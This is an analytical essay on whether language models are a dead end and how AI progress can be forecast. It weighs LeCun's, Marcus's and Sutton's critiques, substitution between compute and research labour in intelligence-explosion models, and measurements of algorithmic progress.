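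Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the arithmetic LeCun uses to support this. A large language model might learn from 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) at about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or 115 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to about 100.

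However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because a child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, while a page of text is far less repetitive. The comparison is also about data rather than design. If LeCun is right, the dead end is learning mainly from text, and a transformer that learned from video might avoid it.

LeCun's proposed replacement is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, therefore uses a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which compresses what a camera sees into a set of numbers and predicts the next set of numbers instead of the next picture. It could predict roughly where a car approaching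 a junction will go and ignore the leaves on the trees behind it.

The versions of JEPA that LeCun and his colleagues published while he was at Meta used transformers trained by backpropagation. These versions changed what the network predicts and kept most of the rest. LeCun also accepts that current systems do well at coding and mathematics, so he could agree with someone who forecasts only that AI will take over most programming.

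Marcus thinks neural networks lack symbols, meaning the explicit rules and variables that ordinary programs use. For years he has proposed combining neural networks with symbols, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he claimed AI companies have done this since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional software. He said that everyone does it but nobody wants to admit it.

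Infobae illustrates the point with Claude Code, whose source code Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. It ran to more than 500,000 lines, and university researchers estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The model's weights aren't lines of code, so the percentage describes only the program around the model. It doesn't measure how much of the work the model does, which makes it weaker support for Marcus than it seems.

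Marcus found further support in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and reported that Astra kept compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Marcus added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

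Astra's notes support Marcus less than a harness does, because programmers write a harness, whereas Astra apparently wrote the notes itself. If a neural network learned to do that in training, it may not need anyone to add symbols from outside. Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works, so we can't yet tell from its notes whether he was right about neural networks or only about the usefulness of symbols.

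Sutton doesn't share the common reading of his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that language models are about "mimicking people". He argues that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system needs a goal and has to learn what happens when it acts. Without a goal, in his view, no answer counts as right, so the system can't check what it has learned.

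In July 2026, Sutton told a conference in China that training on human data had reached its limit because developers had used up many of the best sources. Jin (2026) reports in *强化学习之父* that Sutton expects an "era of experience" to follow, in which systems learn from the results of their own actions. One of his examples was AlphaGo, which improved by playing Go against itself.

Many AI companies hope to get around the shortage with synthetic data, which is training material generated by software. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, who co-founded the new company Oak Lab with Javed, calls this "a big mistake". They base this on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulation that a system's knowledge will always be approximate, so the system has to keep correcting it wherever it is. Javed's example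 is a drone that navigates by echolocation. To produce useful synthetic data for it, someone would first have to understand how such a drone should fly.

Sutton's alternative is an architecture called OaK. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually, and the system uses experience to adjust a separate learning rate for each weight. It also keeps forming new abstractions, which it can use for planning.

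Patel objected that language models can already learn from results, since reinforcement learning had given them the goal of solving mathematics problems and they had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a system looking for a proof can have a goal. But he said mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a mathematical step can be calculated, while those of an action in the world have to be learned.

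Patel then asked why language models couldn't at least be the starting point. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he described as speculation, was that people get attached to it. So Sutton is predicting that something else will overtake language models. He hasn't shown that they have a ceiling, and his evidence is the same selection of historical cases as in *The Bitter Lesson*.

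Sutton also complains that a language model's weights never change once people are using it. This mostly reflects how companies run the models. Javed notes that the company behind the programming tool Cursor does update its models using customer data, although he considers it inefficient to pool everyone's data into one shared update. He doesn't object to training a model on text first, as long as it keeps learning afterwards. A language model that did so would resolve Javed's complaint but perhaps not Sutton's.

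*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it stays fixed, for instance by saving notes and giving them back to the model later. Javed doubts that this is enough. He draws a comparison with people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something the brain had relied on since childhood. Whether notes could ever substitute for that kind of relearning is an empirical question, and neither side offers a test.

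The three critics therefore support one another less than it may seem. LeCun and Sutton both want systems that predict the consequences of actions, but Sutton puts much more weight on reward. Marcus wants programmers to supply some of the structure, which is close to what Sutton warns against in *The Bitter Lesson*. Even if Astra's symbolic notes vindicate Marcus, they don't support Sutton's claim that a system must keep learning. All three would keep neural networks in some form, so the claim that language models are a dead end is much narrower than the claim that deep learning is.

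### Does one design grow out of another?

Even if language models lack something important, developers might add it one small improvement at a time. In the LessWrong post *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis expected language models to keep progressing but thought no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. A reader suggested in the comments that small improvements could still add up to AGI, as small evolutionary changes had added up to human intelligence.

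Ruthenis replied that this works only for a continuous search. Evolution can change a genome slightly, keep what works, and repeat. Training does the same with a network's weights. Both have a common material in which every possible result can be written, and a path of useful intermediate steps from one result to another. Ruthenis saw no such material for technology in general. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. His example from AI was the step to transformers from fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next.

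One opponent answered that progress can be steady without a continuous path between designs, as long as it has many small, independent sources. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 using 21 separate innovations, which affected almost every part of the model. On average, each innovation sped up training by about 14%, since 1.14²¹ is roughly 15.

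Others objected to the example of the transformer. Researchers had reached it by way of LSTMs, attention and shortcuts between layers, and LSTMs had also improved predictably with scale. One participant looked at a graph of how well language models predicted text over time and saw no jump when transformers arrived, and at most a somewhat steeper slope.

Ruthenis then dropped the claim that technology has no continuous space of designs, because the ideas people can conceive might form one. He turned instead to the history of the car. The car came from a series of gradual improvements, but the horse isn't one of its ancestors, even though it was the best personal transport for most of that time. He expects AGI to come in the same way from a line of research that is currently out of favour.

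His main opponent agreed that this often happens, but denied that performance has to jump when it does. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators could contaminate the ice with ammonia. Ruthenis's suggested explanation was that a new approach is usually bad at first, and people switch to it once it is slightly better than the old one. Koh and Magee's battery example fits this pattern, since energy storage improved smoothly while lithium replaced lead-acid.

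So most of the dispute was about two kinds of continuity, one in designs and one in performance. To show that language models are a dead end, Ruthenis would have to identify an ability that no series of changes to them could produce, not just give examples of inventions that came from elsewhere. He made this harder by allowing that the missing piece might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" (LLM means large language model), in which case the successor would arguably still be a language model.

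His opponents' argument is also incomplete. The 21 innovations made it cheaper to train a model to a fixed standard, but they didn't give the model a new ability. These innovations therefore can't show that small improvements will eventually supply whatever is missing. A better argument would show that ordinary improvements produced an ability that sceptics had named in advance.

At least one case now comes close to that. A sceptic in the same discussion proposed several tests aimed at models' weaknesses, including playing unfamiliar board or computer games against average people, and said that current models would be hopeless at such tests. ARC-AGI-3 is similar, although its games are simpler than most commercial ones. ARC Prize reported, in an announcement that Marcus reproduces, that Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels. This is good evidence against the view that language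 models can't cope with new games, if Astra counts as a language model and OpenAI achieved this result by the usual kinds of improvement. OpenAI has published too little about Astra for outsiders to be sure of either.

### What general-purpose models change

The obvious objection to the many-technologies view is that a single model now does jobs that used to need separate systems. Bender lists machine translation and text generation as different technologies, but a chatbot does both, and nobody built it specifically for translation. Most AI systems in 2015 were purpose-built. Some still are, such as AlphaFold or a bank's credit model, but the best-known products are not.

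This weakens the claim about products but doesn't refute it. Two services that run on the same model are likely to improve together, so they shouldn't be forecast separately, as a bicycle and a truck would be. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning still applies in other cases. A court could ask a chatbot whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the chatbot would have no more information about the defendant's future than the older program did.

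The breadth of current models does little to weaken the claim about methods, because a model can do many things without being able to do everything. Piston engines powered cars, ships and aeroplanes but were unsuitable for supersonic flight. LeCun can accept that one model translates, writes code and describes photographs, and still doubt that it could run a robot as capable as a ten-year-old. The models' breadth counts against a critic only if the critic said they would never do something they now do.

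## The case for judging AI as one system of interdependent parts

An aeroplane needs an engine, wings and fuel, and a better engine won't make up for a missing wing. Some people see algorithms, computing power and data in the same way. They accept that these are separate technologies with separate industries, but doubt that anyone can forecast one without the others. They think progress in AI depends heavily on whichever part is furthest behind, so forecasters should find that part and ask whether anyone can improve it or do without it.

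### Why not a general-purpose technology?

The fullest version of the argument is in a 2021 working paper by Vannuccini and Prytkova, which responds to economists who call AI a general-purpose technology. By the usual definition, such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and prompts the industries that use it to innovate. Vannuccini and Prytkova first objected that few firms used AI. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. This objection is weaker now because the data predate chatbots.

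Their other objection, which doesn't depend on how many firms use AI, is that AI has several technologies at its centre. In the standard account, there is one central technology, surrounded by many industries. Better dynamos make factories more productive, and demand from factories pays for better dynamos. With AI, each industry wants a different mix of improvements. Carmakers working on self-driving want more accurate algorithms and faster chips that drain less of the car's battery. Drug companies want algorithms whose answers they can explain, and medical data that privacy rules make hard to get. Since the improvements come from several places at once, it is hard to say where any particular advance began.

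The economists Vannuccini and Prytkova classify AI as a large technical system, like electricity grids, railways and the Internet. Such a system is a network of equipment and organisations that have to work together, although nobody designed the whole. They kept this framework in a 2024 journal article, where they also warned that the AI industry was "rapidly ossifying".

### The part that lags behind

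The historian Thomas Hughes studied how electricity grids grew, notably in *Networks of Power* (1983). He borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind the rest. Hughes used it for a component that lags behind the rest of a technical system, so that inventors and engineers concentrate on it. He thought "bottleneck" was too rigid a word because the parts develop unevenly and the one that lags can change.

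One of his examples is the electricity supply that Thomas Edison built in the 1880s. It used direct current at low voltage, which wasted so much energy in the wires that customers had to live within about a mile of the generator. Edison's engineers reduced the problem with a three-wire layout that needed much less copper, but they couldn't eliminate the energy loss. Other companies avoided the problem by using alternating current, because transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end.

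This makes forecasting harder. If effort concentrates on the part that holds the system back, that part may soon improve fastest, so its past rate of improvement is a poor guide to its future rate.

In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova identified reverse salients in all three parts of AI. The standard design of chips didn't suit neural networks, companies had no orderly way to buy and sell data, and algorithms were too specialised. The problems with chips and algorithms were connected. Designing a chip is so expensive that it pays only if the chip sells in large numbers, but a specialised algorithm has few users and soon becomes obsolete. Chipmakers therefore had no stable target to design for, and programmers had to make do with chips designed for other purposes.

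Chipmakers now have that target because nearly all language models share an architecture. On Hughes's account, we would expect a reverse salient to end this way, though a single case is weak evidence.

Vannuccini and Prytkova also presented data showing that accuracy per weight on image recognition and language tasks fell steadily as models grew. They saw this as a sign that simply making models bigger was becoming less effective. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this ratio has to fall eventually, whatever else larger models can do. If a model with 100 million weights is 80% accurate and one with a billion is 90% accurate, accuracy per weight has fallen by a factor of nearly 9, yet the larger model makes half as many mistakes.

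### When chips decide which algorithms succeed

Computing power also affects which algorithms researchers regard as good. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title as a term for cases where an idea wins "because it is suited to the available software and hardware" and not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that such lotteries can delay progress by making successful ideas look like failures.

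Convolutional networks illustrate this interdependence. LeCun and his colleagues had trained one to read handwritten digits by 1989, but for much of the next two decades many vision researchers thought neural networks had little future. The approach didn't take over computer vision until AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. AlexNet ran on graphics chips that engineers had developed mainly for video games, and larger collections of labelled images also contributed to its success.

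The transformer may have benefited in the same way, because its calculations run in parallel far more easily than an LSTM's. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that chips optimised for transformers will lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model improves a whole passage over several rounds instead of adding one piece at a time. Text diffusion might be better in the long run and still be passed over because nobody has built efficient hardware for it.

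Algorithms also influence hardware. Google designed its Tensor Processing Unit for neural networks that already existed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, partly because this would create a market for that hardware.

It is hard to prove that a particular idea lost a hardware lottery, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The word "lottery" may also exaggerate the role of luck. If Sutton is right that the methods that last are the ones that can use cheap computation, an idea that suits the available chips has a real advantage. But Hooker still gives forecasters a reason to be careful, since anyone who dismissed neural networks in 2005 had seen only how they performed on the computers of that time.

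### How much one part can replace another

Parts can depend on each other to different degrees. Economists often describe this with the formula

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K and L are the amounts of two inputs, and a is the weight on the first. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and no amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

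Suppose computing power (K) and research labour (L) both equal 1, and a is 0.5. Output is then also 1. The table shows what happens if computing power grows and research labour doesn't.

| Relationship | σ | ρ | Output when K = 10 | Output when K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | 1 | 5.5 | 500.5 |
| Borderline | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Complements | 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
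| Needed in fixed proportion | 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the calculation for the first increase is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. However large K becomes, output can't go above 2. (At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use its limit, K^a × L^(1−a), which here is the square root of K.)

The same numbers show why people concentrate on the part that lags. With K at 10, L at 1 and σ at 0.5, 10% more computing power would raise output by only 0.8%, while 10% more research labour would raise it by 9%.

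When two inputs are complements, output has a ceiling, but that ceiling may be close or very far away. At σ = 0.5 it is twice the original output, but at σ = 0.9 it is 512 times. A bottleneck that takes effect only after a 500-fold improvement would make little difference to most forecasts.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Economists have tried to estimate σ for the labour and computing power used in AI research. Interest in these estimates has grown because AI systems may take over much of the research, and the supply of labour could then grow far faster than the supply of chips. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a scenario in which better AI leads to still better AI at an accelerating rate without any more chips.

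*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether an intelligence explosion could happen depends largely on σ. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have caused an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible but not certain, because ideas may still get harder to find.

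Their data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computation for the research it wanted to do. The formula then implies

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the researchers' wage and r is the price of computation. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, companies should use about σ% more computation per researcher. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

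Whitfill and Wu's second version replaced the amount of computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company has ten times as much computation for research but its largest models also take ten times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and large experiments are needed in fixed proportion.

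The estimates differ because one version uses the price of computation and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as buyers do when they can easily switch to whatever has become cheaper. But models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share of the budget on something that is becoming more expensive suggests that it is hard to replace.

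The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computation used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The first fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently.

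*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier news report, though the two may use different categories. The paper proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

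### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if labour and computation are complements, a software intelligence explosion would last only until computation ran short. It also quotes Epoch AI's admission that there was no good estimate of how strong the complementarity is. Epoch AI pointed instead to research on other industries by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in American manufacturing at roughly 0.7. If labour and computation have equal weights, that value would cap output at about five times its original level.

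Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the need for chips would slow a software intelligence explosion but might not prevent it. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If an improvement makes it possible to train a model to a given standard with a tenth of the computation, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments at that standard.

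Efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments on the same chips if small experiments reliably predict the results of larger ones. But if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the latest ones, and use every efficiency gain to make those models more capable rather than to reduce the computation they need, a full-size experiment takes as much computation as before. AI systems that do research might also become better than people at designing small experiments that predict the results of larger ones, which would effectively allow more experiments on the same chips.

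In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought give a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years. These estimates are judgements informed by a model, and they can't replace a measurement of σ.

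### Two improvements that need each other

The tasks within AI research may depend on each other, as researchers and chips may. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same formula to tasks such as choosing an experiment and writing the code for it. His model distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computation.

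Progress can keep accelerating only if AI improves in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, and people become the bottleneck on the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so there is less AI labour for each one. To sustain the acceleration, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both efficiency and the amount of research that the remaining human-only tasks would allow. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the amount of research those tasks would allow, so efficiency is the likely bottleneck.

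Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. He took his main value for σ, 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of the economy, not from measurements of AI research. This matters little because σ doesn't appear in the condition for efficiency. His model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments, so it can't be used to determine which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is correct.

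Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for what might happen if AI helped with only one of two necessary parts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes half the computation. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computation falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. It can never become more than twice as efficient unless the other process improves too. This is the same case as the σ = 0.5 row of the table. During the spurt, progress would appear to accelerate, and someone who extended the trend would badly overestimate later progress.

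Investment, as well as research, may ease a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues include a feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This is slower than improving software because it requires building factories and power stations, but it means that a part that is scarce for a year won't necessarily stay scarce for a decade.

### How connections slow improvement

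The formula deals with two inputs at a time and leaves out how a technology's parts are connected. In *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) derive the rate of improvement from those connections.

In their model, every component has a cost. An engineer picks a component at random and redesigns it, which also means redesigning the components that depend on it. The new costs are random, and the engineer keeps the new design only if the total is lower. Let d be the number of components that have to change together. In the simplest version, once costs have fallen to a fraction c of where they started, the chance that a new design is better is roughly proportional to c^d. Each success cuts costs by a similar percentage, so after m attempts

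dc/dm ∝ −c × c^d, which gives c ∝ m^(−1/d)

Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total if d is 1, 8 times as many if d is 3, and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. Where some components have more connections than others, the one that is hardest to change without disturbing the rest eventually determines how fast the whole technology improves. A component can therefore be a bottleneck even when it is far from any physical limit.

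Costs can fall smoothly even when the parts are strongly connected. If the number of attempts doubles every year and d is 3, costs fall by about 21% a year, which looks like steady exponential progress on a chart. The trend would last only as long as the number of attempts kept doubling.

Nobody seems to have measured d for AI, but it probably varies a lot. A programmer can often replace the AI model inside a harness and change almost nothing else, while changing how a chip represents numbers may require new chips, new software and new training methods. Engineers can reduce d by dividing a design into modules with standard connections between them. The theoretical model leaves this out because it assumes a fixed design and a random search, so it could be too pessimistic about a field whose engineers keep reorganising their designs.

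### Isn't everything a system?

It isn't clear what anyone learns by calling AI a system, since a pencil could be called one too: it needs graphite, wood, paint, and a sawmill that needs electricity. People can also use the label to excuse any failed forecast, because when progress slows they can always find a component that lagged and say it was the reverse salient.

The objection works against the label "system", but not against specific claims that one part depends on another. A forecaster can ignore graphite because pencil-makers can buy more whenever they need it, but has to consider computing power if AI companies can't get enough of it and have no substitute. Forecasters can check both conditions. If σ for computation and labour is well above 1, the two are not interdependent in the way the argument requires, and forecasters have less reason to worry about a chip shortage. Forecasters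 can use the same test to decide what to include in the system. A part belongs if a plausible shortage of it would change the forecast.

By this standard, the case for treating AI as one system is incomplete. A neural network clearly needs an algorithm, data and a computer, but forecasters need to know how far one can make up for another. Estimates for the best-studied pair range from about zero to 2.58. People who hold this view should also name the lagging part in advance, as Vannuccini and Prytkova did in 2021, so that others can check whether they were right.

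### When a bottleneck is a dead end

For someone who judges AI as a system, a dead end is a bottleneck that people can neither improve nor bypass. A shortage of text would make language models a dead end only if the goal required more text than exists, if training on other data or on the results of a model's own attempts couldn't make up for the missing text, and if no change of design would let a model learn enough from less.

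Low-voltage direct current was a dead end for supplying distant customers, but electricity could still reach them through alternating current. Since the 1950s, engineers have also used direct current for some very long power lines, because newer equipment could convert it to and from high voltage. Its usefulness over long distances depended on the other components available at the time.

Companies may not use a bypass even if one exists. Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that once companies have invested in particular chips, software and skills, switching may cost so much that they stay with an inferior design. If language models reached this kind of bottleneck, engineers might already know how to get past it, and the forecast would depend on how long companies took to decide that the change was worth paying for.

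## Can the gains from hardware, algorithms and data be told apart?

Judging AI as a system requires knowing which part is holding back the rest, while converting every improvement into effective compute assumes that each part contributes a separate factor. Both approaches need a measure of how much hardware, algorithms and data have each contributed. Researchers can infer this from models that companies built for other purposes, or they can train pairs of models that differ in only one respect. So far the two methods have given very different answers.

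### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to produce the same benefit. To find it, researchers choose a test and a target score, train models with the old and new methods using several amounts of compute, and compare how much compute each method needs to reach that score. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4.

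For language models, the score is usually the loss, a measure of error in predicting text. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. It can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict a text perfectly. The lowest possible loss is called the irreducible loss.

The gain may depend on the score at which the methods are compared. If reaching a lower loss would take 10²¹ FLOP with the old method and 10²⁰ with the new one, the gain at that loss is 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the old method with compute C does as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). A single figure like 4 is the value of that function at one level of compute.

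The function can also be undefined. If the old method levels off below the chosen score, no amount of compute would let it reach that score, so we can't say how many times more efficient the new method is.

### Inferring progress from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the *Rosetta Stone* study. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on standard collections of text. They began with a known formula for the loss,

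L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, E is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts, and estimated those amounts from the data.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so gains in effective model size and effective data multiply. If better methods doubled effective data every 12 months and effective model size every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months. The actual estimate of this doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

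Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that they hadn't observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, but later writers often quote the number as a measurement. Over the same period, physical compute grew about a million-fold.

The size of a factor's contribution can depend on which factor is counted first. One study therefore divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The result is a compromise between the answers that different orders give. By this method, larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement since 2012, and better algorithms for 5 to 40%. Between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3, scale accounted for about 93%.

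Ho and colleagues acknowledged that developers often introduced better methods and bigger models at the same time, so the data contain few cases of one without the other. They also acknowledged that their method can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so what they call algorithmic progress includes both.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the fitted formula also produces a single growth rate by averaging over different levels of performance. This is harmless if the rate is the same at every level. The alternative is to pick one level and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, but few models reach any given level, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with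 a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

### Why companies' choices distort the estimate

Whitfill (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which is clearly false. Developers also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

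Suppose that developers with better methods also use more data. Their models do well for both reasons, but of the two, the formula includes only data, so it attributes the whole gain to data. The estimated benefit of data is then too high and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a developer whose methods are good enough to produce the best model with a modest amount of data has little reason to pay for more.

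Whitfill thinks there is some evidence for the second pattern. Other researchers ran experiments that held the method fixed and found that β, which determines how quickly the loss falls as data grows, was about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04 and attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. But the rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so if 0.37 is right, their estimate of the rate is about nine times too high.

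Dividing the rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain over the whole period to about threefold, since the ninth root of 22,000 is about 3. That correction is almost certainly too drastic. Whitfill worked out the bias only for data and describes the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons.

In simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when better methods tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The figures depend on how much developers' methods vary, which Whitfill had to assume. Anson Ho accepted the point in the Epoch AI article and called it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

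### Taking a transformer apart

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign methods or compute at random. Gundlach and colleagues did something close to this in a study first published in November 2025 and since revised. They started with a tiny modern transformer, with 3.6 million weights, and ran ablations, which remove or revert one part of a system to measure what it contributed. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

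Most of the parts made little difference to efficiency. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, raised efficiency by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order raised it by a factor of 1.44. Replacing the basic optimizer, the rule for adjusting the weights, with the modern standard raised it by a factor of 1.67. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each step of the network instead of after it. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training changed efficiency by less than 5%.

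They then reverted four parts at once, to get something like the transformer of 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as this older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the earlier change from an LSTM to a transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

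Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the four later changes. The step from the LSTM to the early transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the prediction (21.7 ÷ 3.55) and the measurement (7.9 ÷ 1.33).

Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car wasn't designed for it. Someone who tested every old part this way would count some of the same incompatibility against each one, and so would overestimate how much the newer parts had contributed.

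The size of this effect is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9, so the four changes together fall only modestly short of 3.55. Both methods still give a combined gain below the product of the separate gains, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply published ablation results together.

The experiments also left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research for three improvements they hadn't tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product of these three and 7.9 is about 76, and 22,000 is 290 times larger than that.

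### The transformer's advantage has no single size

They attribute the gap to some improvements being worth more at larger scales. To test this, they trained transformers with up to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each design, the loss above the irreducible level fell as a power of compute. Ten times as much compute reduced this part of the loss by about 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

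This difference looks small, but it means that an LSTM falls further and further behind.

| Where the comparison is made | Compute the LSTM needs, as a multiple of the transformer's |
|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the irreducible level | 7.9 |
| Loss 2.5 above the irreducible level | 29 |
| 2017 compute levels, by extrapolation | About 77 |

No single number describes how much better a transformer is. Ho and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but their formula let the gain vary little with scale. They also cited research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a researcher with little computing power could have compared the two and reasonably kept the LSTM.

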